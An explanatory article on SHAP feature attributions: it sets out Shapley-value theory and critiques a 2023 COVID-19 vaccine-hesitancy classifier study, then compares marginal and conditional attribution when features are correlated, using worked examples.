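# SHAP attributions as an audit of what drives a model's outputs: a vaccine-willingness classifier, correlated cultural variables, and proxy reliance in large models

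## What does a Shapley attribution measure?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods, and a popular software package, for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. It takes a single output, such as an estimated 20% chance that a survey respondent would accept a vaccine, and assigns each input a share of the gap between that figure and the model's average output. It sets the shares using a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how members of a group might share what they produce together. Analysts often use the results to say which factors "drive" a prediction. In 2023, for example, researchers applied SHAP to a classifier of willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine and concluded that ethnicity, religion and politics helped drive refusal. Whether SHAP can support such a conclusion depends on what its numbers measure.

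A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here people who would take the vaccine and people who would not. Its inputs, such as age, party, or an answer about trust in government, are called features, and each is coded as a number. The prediction is the model's output for one person, usually a probability. An attribution is the share of that output credited to one feature.

These shares can be read directly from some models, such as a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that tree ensembles and neural networks involve too many operations to be read this way. Features also interact in these models, so the effect of one answer can depend on another, and then it isn't obvious which answer to attribute the effect to.

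### Dividing the credit in a game

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution to this sort of problem in 1953, for players rather than features. Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) describes a set of players $N$, any group of which is a coalition, and a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(S)$ each coalition $S$ can obtain. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day, and ask how much of the profit is due to each employee when everybody turns up.

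Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and to credit each with the amount by which the payoff rises on arrival. In his own later restatement, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, wrote $P_i$ for the set of players who come before player $i$, and defined the value as an expectation over all orders:

$$\phi_i = E\left[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\right]$$

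In words, a Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players can arrive. Many orders put the same people ahead of player $i$, so it is common to group them and write the average as a sum over coalitions. With $n$ players,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S:\, i \notin S} w_S\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr), \qquad w_S = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out player $i$, and $s$ is the number of players in $S$. The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to that coalition. The weight $w_S$ is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

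One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove. The left glove's owner completes a pair unless they arrive first, so their value is 2/3. The owner of a right glove adds a dollar only by arriving after the left glove and before the other right one. This happens in one order out of six, so their value is 1/6. Either right glove could complete the pair, and the rule splits the credit between them, whereas in a competitive market the oversupplied right gloves would sell for nothing.

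Shapley justified this rule axiomatically, by listing properties that a division ought to have and showing that only one division has them all. The textbook statement by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The Shapley value*, uses four such properties.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
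- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same people play two games and pool the payoffs, each player's share of the pool is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

Some lists of the Shapley axioms have only three entries. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* applies the efficiency axiom to any coalition that accounts for the whole payoff by itself. This already forces a null player's share to zero, so it needs no separate axiom for null players.

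Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which extended this argument to a wide class of explanation methods. Others had already computed Shapley values for models. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, some with no apparent link to game theory, all explain an output as a starting value plus one number per feature. They then proved that only the Shapley value meets three conditions within that class. The numbers must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get zero. The third condition, consistency, requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

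### A model is not yet a game

Unlike a company, which can open with half its staff, a classifier built on thirty answers needs all thirty to produce an output, so it has none for a case where only the distrust answer is known. Someone has to define the output when only some features are known. That definition is the value function, the $v$ in Shapley's formula.

The respondent's own answers fill in the known features, but the missing ones need substitutes. Chen and colleagues show that the results can be arbitrary if all the substitutes come from a single reference record. They explain a linear model's prediction for a man from his height, weight and gender, using a reference record of zeros. His gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models and their inputs are equivalent.

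The usual remedy is to draw the substitutes from many records, called the background data, which are often a sample of the training set. To find the value of "distrust only", the software keeps the respondent's distrust answer, copies every other answer from one background record, and runs the model on the hybrid. It does the same with each of the other background records and averages the outputs. If $E$ is the set of background records and $\bar S$ the set of missing features, then

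$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b \in E} f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the respondent's record and $b$ is a record from the background data. With no features known, $v$ is just the average output over the background data. This is the base value, the point from which every attribution counts.

The background data therefore help determine what the attributions measure. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining a mortality-risk model using older men as the background data. The attributions for an older man then explain how his risk differs from that of other older men. If the background were the whole population, his age and sex would presumably receive much of the attribution.

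The Shapley axioms do not help an analyst choose which game to set up. As Chen and colleagues stress, every value function yields attributions that satisfy the axioms for its own game. The theorem shows only that these attributions are unique within each game.

The choice of value function matters most when features are correlated. Of the two standard value functions, marginal attribution fills in missing features independently of the known ones, while conditional attribution fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

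### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two features, distrust of the government and fear of side effects, and its average predicted willingness is 0.70. For a respondent who reports both, the average prediction is 0.50 when only the distrust is known, 0.60 when only the fear is known, and 0.20 when both are known. Either feature can be revealed first, so there are two possible orders.

| Order | Contribution of distrust | Contribution of fear |
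|---|---|---|
| Distrust, then fear | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Fear, then distrust | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 |
| Average (the attribution) | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The attributions sum to −0.50, which is the full distance from 0.70 to 0.20, as efficiency requires.

Distrust alone lowers the output by 0.20, and fear alone lowers it by 0.10. The remaining 0.20 of the drop appears only when the two occur together, and the Shapley rule assigns half of it to each. This equal split is a sensible fairness convention, but it doesn't correspond to anything inside the classifier.

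Removing the distrust answer raises the output by 0.40, to 0.60, not by the 0.30 that its attribution of −0.30 might suggest. The attribution is smaller in size because it averages this case with the one in which distrust comes first and lowers the output by only 0.20.

The attributions in this example are in units of probability, but analysts often explain a classifier's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) instead. An attribution of −0.30 in log-odds does not mean a drop of thirty percentage points.

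### From one person to a whole sample

The attributions in the table are local, meaning they explain one prediction for one person. Claims such as "distrust matters most to this model" need a global attribution. The usual one is the mean absolute value, which averages a feature's local attributions across everyone in the sample, ignoring their signs. If the signs were kept, positive and negative attributions would cancel. For example, if distrust gets −0.30 for one respondent and +0.30 for another, its plain average is zero, even though it moved both predictions substantially.

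A global attribution combines how strongly a feature affects the output with how many people it affects. Lundberg and Lee give a formula for linear models with independent features, in which the attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose that belonging to a minority that makes up 5% of the sample lowers the output by 0.40. Each member then gets an attribution of −0.38 and everybody else gets +0.02, so the global attribution, measured as the mean absolute value, is 0.038. Suppose another yes-or-no feature splits the sample in half and lowers the output by 0.08. Its attributions are −0.04 and +0.04, and their mean absolute value is 0.040. The second feature ranks higher, although its effect is a fifth as large.

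A SHAP summary plot shows the individual attributions behind each feature's average. It has one row per feature, usually with the highest global attribution at the top, and one dot per person in each row. A dot's horizontal position shows the local attribution, which is to the right of zero if the feature raised that person's output and to the left if it lowered it. The dot's colour shows the person's value for the feature, typically from blue for low to red for high. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) includes plots of this kind for a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on a US health survey. Predicted mortality in that model rises with age and falls with income, so the dots for older people lie on the right of the age row and the dots for richer people lie on the left of the income row.

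In a vaccine classifier, we would expect the red dots for distrust to be on the left. A wide scatter of dots of the same colour is worth examining because it means the same answer got different attributions for different people. This cannot happen under marginal attribution if the model has no interactions.

### How the software estimates the values

The exact formula requires evaluating the value function on every subset of the features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Each subset takes many runs of the model, one per background record. The software therefore needs a faster method for all but small problems.

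Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It samples a limited number of feature subsets, computes the value function for each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose inputs indicate which features were present. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with particular weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets, and infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the regression to match the base value and the model's prediction exactly.

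In the two-feature example, the regression must match 0.70 and 0.20 exactly. An additive formula cannot also match both 0.50 and 0.60, so it misses each by 0.10, with coefficients of −0.30 and −0.20. With many features, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the subsets, so its results have some sampling noise.

TreeSHAP is faster but works only on decision trees and ensembles of them. A decision tree is a series of tests on the features, ending in a leaf that holds a number. Chen and colleagues' survey of the algorithms describes two versions. Interventional TreeSHAP calculates what each leaf adds to each feature's attribution for every background record. It gives exact marginal attributions in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of records. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no separate background data. When it reaches a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and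 weights them by how many training records went each way. The result is a biased approximation of conditional attribution.

For an ensemble, both versions compute attributions for each tree separately and add them up, which the additivity axiom justifies. It matters which version an analyst ran, because the two estimate different quantities and people tend to call both "SHAP values".

### Protected attributes, proxies and reliance

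In an audit for discrimination, a protected attribute is a characteristic that a decision should not, or legally may not, be based on. Religion, for example, is a protected attribute when a landlord chooses between tenants. A proxy is an input that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. An employer who never asks about applicants' sex can usually guess it from their first names, so first name is a proxy for sex.

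A model's reliance on an input is how much its output changes when that input changes and the rest stay fixed. For example, someone who gets two car insurance quotes online, changing only the postcode, has measured how much the quote relies on the postcode.

A model can rely on a feature that gets an attribution of zero. In a linear model with marginal attribution, a respondent of exactly average age gets an age attribution of zero, however large the weight on age, because the attribution is proportional to the respondent's distance from the average. The output may still change a lot if the same respondent is made twenty years older.

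Proxies are a further complication. In their mortality paper, Chen and colleagues point out that a linear model can depend implicitly, through correlated features, on a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately left out.

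## How did the vaccine-willingness study use SHAP, and what did it find?

In *Cultural-aware Machine Learning based Analysis of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, Alharbi, Chan-Olmsted and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict whether a given person would accept the vaccine, and to learn enough about refusal to help design vaccination campaigns. They trained a classifier on survey answers about the vaccine and about the sensitive subjects of culture and politics. They then used two explanation methods, one of them SHAP, to find out which answers its predictions depended on.

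The study probably grew out of an earlier project at the University of Florida. UF Research's *AI Catalyst Fund Awardees 2020* (2020) lists three of the four researchers as leading a plan for a "culturally aware" system that would tailor public information to different social groups. As part of that project, the same three, Chen, Chan-Olmsted and Thai (2023), analysed 49 interviews with people from various ethnic groups. The interviewees could name obstacles to getting information, but they either didn't realise or couldn't explain how their cultural background shaped their experience. If people cannot report the influence of culture themselves, researchers may look for it in a model trained on their answers.

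### The survey

The researchers first tested the reliability of their questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In autumn 2021 they ran the main survey across the United States through Qualtrics, a company that supplies panels of respondents. They collected data on 125 possible factors in vaccine hesitancy, including media habits, trust in health agencies, worries about the vaccine and cultural characteristics.

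The study was about ethnic minorities, so Qualtrics used soft quotas (targets that a panel company aims for but may miss) to keep three groups in proportion to their share of the population. The researchers put those shares at 18.1% for Hispanic Americans, 13.4% for African Americans and 5.9% for Asian Americans.

The researchers turned the answers into numbers in two ways. For ordered answers, such as those from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", they used label coding, which numbers the options in sequence. For unordered ones, such as gender, they used one-hot coding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column.

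### Choosing a model

Alharbi and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier. Three use decision trees: a single tree; a random forest, which combines many trees grown with some randomness; and XGBoost, which adds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. The others were k-nearest neighbours, which classifies people by the answers of the most similar respondents; a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between the two classes; and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables.

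The researchers chose each model's settings by trying 30 random combinations with 5-fold cross-validation. This splits the data into five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Using ten or fifteen parts instead changed performance by only about 1%.

The random forest with both kinds of coding had the highest accuracy, at 88.8%, with 88.5% precision and 98% recall. XGBoost with one-hot coding was second, at 87.3% accuracy. That 1.5-point gap is not much larger than the difference made by changing the number of folds, so a slightly different procedure could easily have ranked another model first. The researchers explained only the random forest, reasoning that a trustworthy explanation requires a model that predicts well.

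### How many of the unwilling did it recognise?

Precision and recall measure how well the model identifies one of the two answers, the "positive class". Alharbi and colleagues don't say which answer that was, but it was probably "willing", because positive SHAP values in their plot mean willingness. In that case, precision is the share of people labelled willing who were willing, and recall is the share of willing people whom the model labelled willing.

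These figures leave out how well the model did on people who would refuse, but we can infer it. Let $\pi$ be the share of respondents who were willing. With a recall of 98%, correct "willing" labels make up $0.98\pi$ of the sample, and the model wrongly labels the remaining $0.02\pi$ unwilling. With a precision of 88.5%, there are 11.5 false "willing" labels for every 88.5 correct ones, so the false ones make up $0.98\pi \times 0.115/0.885$, or about $0.127\pi$. An accuracy of 88.8% means that the two kinds of error add up to 11.2% of the sample:

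$$0.020\pi + 0.127\pi = 0.112, \qquad \pi \approx 0.76$$

About 76% of respondents were therefore willing. For every 1,000 people, the forest's results would look like this:

| | Labelled willing | Labelled unwilling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 745 | 15 | 760 |
| Unwilling | 97 | 143 | 240 |

The forest correctly classified 143 of the 240 unwilling people, or about 60%. This estimate is sensitive to rounding, since an unrounded recall anywhere between 97.5% and 98.5% would put the share between 54% and 64%.

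A classifier that labelled everyone "willing" would be right 76% of the time, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 100%. The forest is about 13 points more accurate and makes fewer than half as many errors, so it did learn something about refusal. When it labelled someone unwilling, it was right about nine times in ten. Its recall of 98% is less impressive than it looks, because labelling everyone "willing" would score higher.

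The same arithmetic gives the last two columns for the other models.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Willing (inferred) | Unwilling recognised (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, both codings | 88.8% | 88.5% | 98% | 76% | 60% |
| XGBoost, one-hot | 87.3% | 90% | 94.3% | 79% | 62% |
| SVM | 87.1% | 91% | 92% | 75% | 72% |
| XGBoost, label | 86.7% | 88.2% | 95% | 75% | 61% |
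| Random forest, one-hot | 86% | 88% | 96% | 82% | 41% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 82.7% | 85% | 94.4% | 78% | 41% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 90% | 87.3% | 80% | 60% |
| TabNet | 80% | 81.2% | 96% | 76% | 29% |

The share of willing people ranges from 75% to 82% across the rows, although all the models used the same survey. The variation presumably comes from rounding and averaging across folds, so the last column is only approximate too. Even so, the SVM seems to have recognised clearly more of the unwilling people than the forest did, though its accuracy was 1.7 points lower. It would have been a reasonable model to explain in a study of refusal, since accuracy depends mostly on classifying willing people correctly when three in four people are willing.

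The forest wrongly predicted that roughly two in five of the people who would refuse the vaccine would accept it, so their SHAP values explain that wrong prediction rather than their refusal.

### What SHAP found

Alharbi and colleagues drew a SHAP summary plot of the forest's 20 most important features. They say that they ordered the features by the sum of their SHAP values, presumably ignoring the signs. They single out five of the 20, in this order:

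- whether the vaccine is necessary for healthy people too
- whether the respondent trusts the vaccine
- whether the respondent distrusts it because of its approval status
- whether possible side effects prevent the respondent from getting it
- whether the respondent attributes COVID-19 to the actions of a small, powerful group.

Several of these questions are almost about the decision itself. Someone who strongly agrees that side effects prevent them from getting the vaccine has more or less said that they won't get it. A competent classifier would very likely give such an answer a lot of weight, so a campaign designer learns little from its high rank.

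The researchers then divided the features into "rational" and "irrational". Rational features are concerns they consider understandable on health grounds, such as side effects, long-term harm, the speed of the vaccine's development and doubts about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had at first authorised the vaccines only for emergency use. Irrational features are cultural characteristics, rumours (including conspiracy theories) and political affiliation, under which they also discuss belief in government. They conclude that the irrational features are strongly associated with vaccine rejection.

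This division is the researchers' own judgement, and the SHAP calculation does not use it, since it treats every column alike. The division is also debatable. The researchers themselves write that rumours take advantage of the government's "long history of injustice". For someone whose community has been through that history, distrust of the government may be as understandable as a worry about side effects.

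Their main example of an irrational feature is how respondents feel about their own ethnicity. They conclude from the summary plot that most people who feel negative about it refuse the vaccine, but the plot can't show this. A dot to the left of zero means only that the feature lowered the model's output for that respondent, and the base value here is probably close to 0.76. If a respondent's feelings about their ethnicity get an attribution of −0.10 and their other attributions cancel out, the forest's output is about 0.66, and it still labels them willing. The researchers could have checked whether most such people refuse simply by counting them in the survey data.

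The researchers draw a similar unsupported conclusion about a respondent whose dot they circle in the plot. This person had little concern about side effects, and that answer got a positive attribution. They conclude that the person decides to get vaccinated, but one positive attribution out of many does not determine even the model's prediction, let alone the person's decision.

The paper's introduction describes SHAP as a way to identify characteristics "independently associated" with acceptance or rejection. In medical statistics, this phrase usually means that an association remains after adjusting for other factors, typically in a regression. A Shapley value is not adjusted in this way, because it also counts what a feature contributes when closely related features are missing. Suppose trust in the FDA and trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) overlap so much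 that neither improves the prediction once the other is known. An adjusted analysis would find little independent association for either, but if the forest uses both, each can still get a sizeable attribution.

### A second explainer for groups of features

SHAP gives each feature its own attribution, but the researchers argue that no single variable captures a person's cultural identity. They therefore used a different method to measure the combined effect of related features.

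They started from PGM-Explainer, which Vu and Thai introduced in 2020 to explain neural networks that work on graphs, meaning data made up of nodes and links. PGM stands for probabilistic graphical model, a diagram that represents which variables depend on which. The adapted version, Tabular-PGM, works on survey records in four steps:

1. Take a respondent's record and randomly perturb some of its features, with a probability set in advance.
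2. Run the forest on both the original and the perturbed record.
3. Repeat this many times, noting which perturbations go along with changes in the prediction.
4. Fit a graphical model to the results, and read a feature's importance from the strength of its link to the prediction.

The researchers averaged the importance values over five runs. To measure the importance of a group of features, they treated the group as a single node and perturbed its members together. The four groups were culture, demographics, the vaccine, and COVID-19 information, which includes rumours and social media posts.

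Across the whole sample, the vaccine and information groups tied for the strongest link to the forest's predictions, followed by culture. The vaccine group's top position fits the SHAP ranking. The researchers then applied Tabular-PGM to the records of respondents from each ethnic minority, using the forest they had already trained on everyone. All of the study's findings by ethnic group come from this step, which did not use SHAP.

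| Respondents | Strongest group in the results | Second strongest | Main influence according to the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | Vaccine | Not stated | Vaccine trust and approval |
| African American | Culture | Vaccine | Culture, such as religion and ethnic affiliation |
| Hispanic | COVID-19 information | Vaccine | Culture, such as religion and ethnic affiliation |

The abstract and conclusion disagree with the results section about Hispanic respondents. In the results, COVID-19 information ranks first for this group and the vaccine second, so culture is not in the top two. The results section is probably more reliable, because it refers to a specific graph and makes the same point twice. A health department that read only the abstract might work with churches to reach Hispanic residents, although the study's analysis pointed to what people were seeing on social media.

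Related work by two of the same researchers doesn't resolve the conflict, because it compared cultural factors with one another as predictors of how much people valued COVID-19 information. In *COVID-19 information seeking behavior versus value perception among U.S. ethnic/racial minorities*, Kim, Chan-Olmsted and Chen (2023) found that social identity was the strongest predictor among Hispanic respondents, while cultural identity stood out for African Americans and social capital for Asian Americans.

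A strong link between the culture group and the predictions for African American respondents could come partly from class or income, because the group includes social identity, for which the researchers give socioeconomic status as an example. The group's overall strength isn't enough to determine whether it does. The abstract mentions religion and ethnic affiliation, which is more specific than a result for the whole group can support.

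Group size could also affect the results, because perturbing twenty answers at once will usually change a prediction more than perturbing five, even if no single answer in the larger group is especially important. The researchers name only the key members of each group and don't discuss any correction for size.

### What the paper leaves out

Alharbi and colleagues published the study as a six-page paper in the proceedings of the 2023 IEEE International Conference on Communications. They may have cut some of the missing details for space, but several of those details determine what the SHAP results mean.

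The most important unclear detail is which variant of SHAP the researchers used. They describe SHAP as designed for neural networks, but their model is a random forest, for which TreeSHAP would be the natural choice. They also say that SHAP approximates Shapley values of the model's "conditional expectation function". This suggests conditional attribution, but Lundberg and Lee used the same language before simplifying the calculation by treating features as independent. The plot could therefore show either marginal or conditional attributions.

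The researchers also don't describe the background data, if they used any. It is unclear which forest they explained, because they say they based their final analyses on the average of the models from 5-, 10- and 15-fold cross-validation. They could have averaged the attributions of several forests or only their accuracy scores.

The study does not report correlations among the features. The survey had separate questions about trust in the vaccine, its approval, the FDA and the CDC, so many of the answers must be strongly related. Religion, ethnicity and political views are probably related as well.

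The SHAP ranking also has no error bars, and the researchers don't report how much the Tabular-PGM values varied between the five runs. If the fourth and fifth features are nearly tied, for example, their order may mean nothing.

The text doesn't give the sample size either, and refers readers to an online repository for the dataset's statistics. It also doesn't make clear whether the sample included people outside the three minorities. These gaps matter most for Asian Americans, the smallest group. If there were 1,000 respondents and they mirrored the whole country, about 59 would be Asian American, and at the overall rate of refusal about 14 of those would be unwilling. If the 1,000 came only from the three minorities, in the same ratio, about 158 would be Asian American, and about 38 of those would be unwilling. Either way, the numbers are small for a claim about what influences Asian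 American communities the most.

### The appeal as a template for audits

Despite these gaps, an auditor might want to copy the study's design. The study's records include sensitive characteristics, which are often missing from the data auditors have. SHAP and Tabular-PGM don't examine the model's internals, so they can be used on models too complex to read. SHAP ranks more than a hundred inputs in a list where anyone can look up religion or ethnicity, and the plot shows the direction of each effect. Grouping the features addresses the objection that a sensitive characteristic may be spread thinly over many columns. Breaking the results down by ethnic group lets the auditor check whether the model treats the same inputs differently across groups.

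An auditor could follow the same steps to explain a lending model's loan approvals. The method would suit this purpose better in one respect, because the lending model makes the decisions the auditor wants to explain. Alharbi and colleagues wanted to understand people, and their forest was only a stand-in that misjudged about 40% of those who would refuse the vaccine. The auditor would still have to work out whether a low rank for religion means that the model makes little use of it or that correlated features have received the credit.

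## How do attributions change when features are correlated?

Suppose most religious respondents in a survey support the same party. A classifier trained on the survey could use party alone, religion alone, or both, and predict about equally well. How SHAP divides the credit between the two features depends on which value function the analyst chose.

As before, $f$ is the model, $x$ the respondent's record, and $S$ and $\bar S$ the known and missing features. If $X$ is a record drawn at random from the population, the marginal value function is

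$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

and the conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

To find the value of "party only", marginal attribution fills in religion using answers from the whole population, while conditional attribution uses only answers from people who share the respondent's party. Both keep the correlations among the missing features, but marginal attribution breaks the link between the missing features and the known ones.

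### Two correlated features

The simplest case is a linear model with two features, $f(x) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. Call the first feature party and the second religion, and treat each as a score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Someone's expected religion score is then $r$ times their party score, and the other way round. The four values are:

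| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Party | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1 + rb_2x_1$ |
| Religion | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2 + rb_1x_2$ |
| Both | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ |

Under the marginal value function, party adds $b_1x_1$ whether it comes first or second, so its attribution is $b_1x_1$. Under the conditional one, party adds $b_1x_1 + rb_2x_1$ if it comes first and $b_1x_1 - rb_1x_2$ if it comes second. The average is

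$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\left(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2\right)$$

The last term also appears in religion's attribution with the opposite sign, so it transfers attribution between the two features without changing the total. It is zero when $r = 0$.

Now suppose $r = 0.8$ and a respondent is one standard deviation above average on both scores, so $x = (1, 1)$.

| Weights (party, religion) | Output | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
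|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) |

The model in the first row does not use religion, but religion still gets a conditional attribution of 0.4. If we learn the respondent's religion first, we expect a party score of 0.8 and therefore an output of 0.8. If we learn party first, religion adds nothing. The attribution is the average of 0.8 and 0.

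The model in the second row uses both features heavily, in opposite directions. Learning the party score first adds 1 directly, but it also raises the expected religion score to 0.8, which subtracts 0.8. Party therefore gets an attribution of only 0.2, and religion gets −0.2. Raising the religion score by one standard deviation while leaving party alone would lower the output by 1, but an auditor who saw these attributions might conclude that the model barely uses religion.

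Conditional attributions can look even stranger for a respondent with an unusual combination of scores. With weights (1, 0) and a respondent at $(1, -1)$, party gets 1.4 and religion gets −0.4. The religion score made a low output likely, so party gets extra credit because the output is higher than expected.

These transfers also affect global rankings. In the first model, the mean absolute attributions are 0.80 for party and 0 for religion under the marginal method, and 0.58 and 0.32 under the conditional method. For about 30% of people, religion gets the larger conditional attribution, although the model doesn't use it. In the second model, both features average 0.80 under the marginal method and 0.29 under the conditional method. If that model also contained an unrelated distrust score with a weight of 0.5, distrust would average 0.40 under either method, so it would rank last by marginal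 attribution and first by conditional.

### Should an unused feature get any credit?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and used the marginal one as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal function is the right definition. In their main example, a model has two yes-or-no inputs that always agree, and its output copies the first. Conditional attribution splits the credit equally between them, although the second input has no effect on the output.

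Their argument rests on a distinction between a fact about a person and the entry for it in the person's record. Changing the party listed in a record doesn't change the person's politics. To measure how the entry affects the output, an analyst should therefore set the entry and let the other entries vary as they normally do, which is what the marginal value function describes. In causal inference, this is an intervention on the model's inputs, and unlike causal variants of the Shapley value, it needs no assumptions about what causes what in the world. People often call marginal attributions "interventional" for this reason, but Chen and colleagues, in their survey of algorithms, prefer "marginal" to avoid ambiguity.

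The null-player axiom gives zero to a player who never adds value in the game, but under the conditional value function, religion adds value in the game even when it cannot change the model's output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore restates the axiom for the model itself, requiring that a feature that cannot change the output get zero. Marginal attribution meets this requirement, which the paper calls Dummy, but conditional attribution does not.

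Sundararajan and Najmi also show the failure on real data. They fitted a linear model of disease progression to the records of 442 diabetes patients, using a method that sets the weights of less useful features to zero. The model dropped seven of the ten features, but conditional attribution still gave them credit. They warn that in a fairness audit, an explanation might suggest that a model depends on a feature the developer had kept out of it. They prefer to fill in missing features from a single reference record. This guarantees that unused features get zero attribution, but the other attributions then depend on which record the analyst picks.

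### Predictions for implausible people

The case against marginal attribution is that it runs the model on people who are unlikely to exist. In the party and religion example, people with a party score of 1 have an average religion score of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about one in 740 of them has a religion score below −1. Marginal attribution fills in religion from the whole population, so about one in six hybrid records has a score that low.

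Evaluating a linear model on unrealistic combinations of feature values does no harm, because its weights are the same everywhere. A forest or a neural network may have had no training records with such combinations, so its outputs for them can be more or less arbitrary. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in, garbage-out problem. The data manifold is the part of the space of possible records where real ones lie.

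One experiment used artificial data for which the right explanation was known. Each record had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, apart from some noise. In 1% of the records, the first five features disagreed with the other fifteen. A model trained to detect these outliers did so with perfect accuracy. An explanation of its output counted as wrong unless those five features got the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and about two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

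The experiment was a severe test because the model was built to flag unusual combinations of feature values, and marginal attribution creates them. The problem would probably be smaller for a vaccine classifier, but the experiment shows that marginal attributions can mislead even when a model makes no mistakes on real records.

Frye and colleagues also argue that models that behave identically on the data should get the same explanation. Otherwise, a developer could rewrite a model to hide its dependence on a sensitive feature without changing its decisions. Suppose party and religion are perfectly correlated, and one model copies party while another copies religion. The two models give the same output for every real person. For a person at (1, 1), marginal attributions are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, while conditional attributions are (0.5, 0.5) for both.

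Janzing and colleagues would presumably reply that the two models really are different. That difference would matter in practice if somebody used the models in another country where party and religion were not correlated, but not within the original population.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, also defend conditional attribution and measure how far Kernel SHAP differs from it. In simulations with a linear model and three normally distributed features, Kernel SHAP had a larger error than each of their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They also compared the methods on a real mortgage-default model. For one customer, a certain group of features lowered the predicted risk more than any other group according to Kernel SHAP, but raised it more than any other according to their preferred conditional method.

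The simulations can't settle the dispute because Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional attributions as the truth and measured error against them. A defender of marginal attribution would read the same results as showing that Kernel SHAP correctly computes a different quantity. The simulations do show that the choice between marginal and conditional attribution matters even at correlations that most survey researchers would ignore.

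Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". They accept the complaint about implausible records, and add that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. In the party and religion example, suppose the data include a second religion column that is an exact copy of the first. The model with weights (1, 0) still uses only party, so its outputs do not change. But the conditional attribution of party falls from 0.60 to 0.47, and each religion column gets 0.27, so religion as a whole now appears to matter more than party. As Kumar and colleagues point out, two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers because one listed a redundant column and the other did not.

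### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the two value functions depends on what the analyst wants to learn. They recommend marginal attribution, which they call being "true to the model", for finding out how a particular model works. They recommend conditional attribution, or being "true to the data", for learning about the world from the data when the model itself is of no special interest. They support this with three experiments.

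In the first, Chen and colleagues used their linear model of five-year mortality, trained on the records of 25,535 Americans. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They computed attributions for these four features and for body mass index, which was not an input. Marginal attribution gave body mass index zero. Conditional attribution gave it some of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features, presumably waist circumference most of all. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help find models that depend indirectly on an excluded sensitive feature.

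In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict which LendingClub borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, set them to their average values one at a time from the top, and recorded how much the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average, which is what the test measured. Real applicants also can't always change one feature alone. Paying off a loan, for instance, may reduce their savings.

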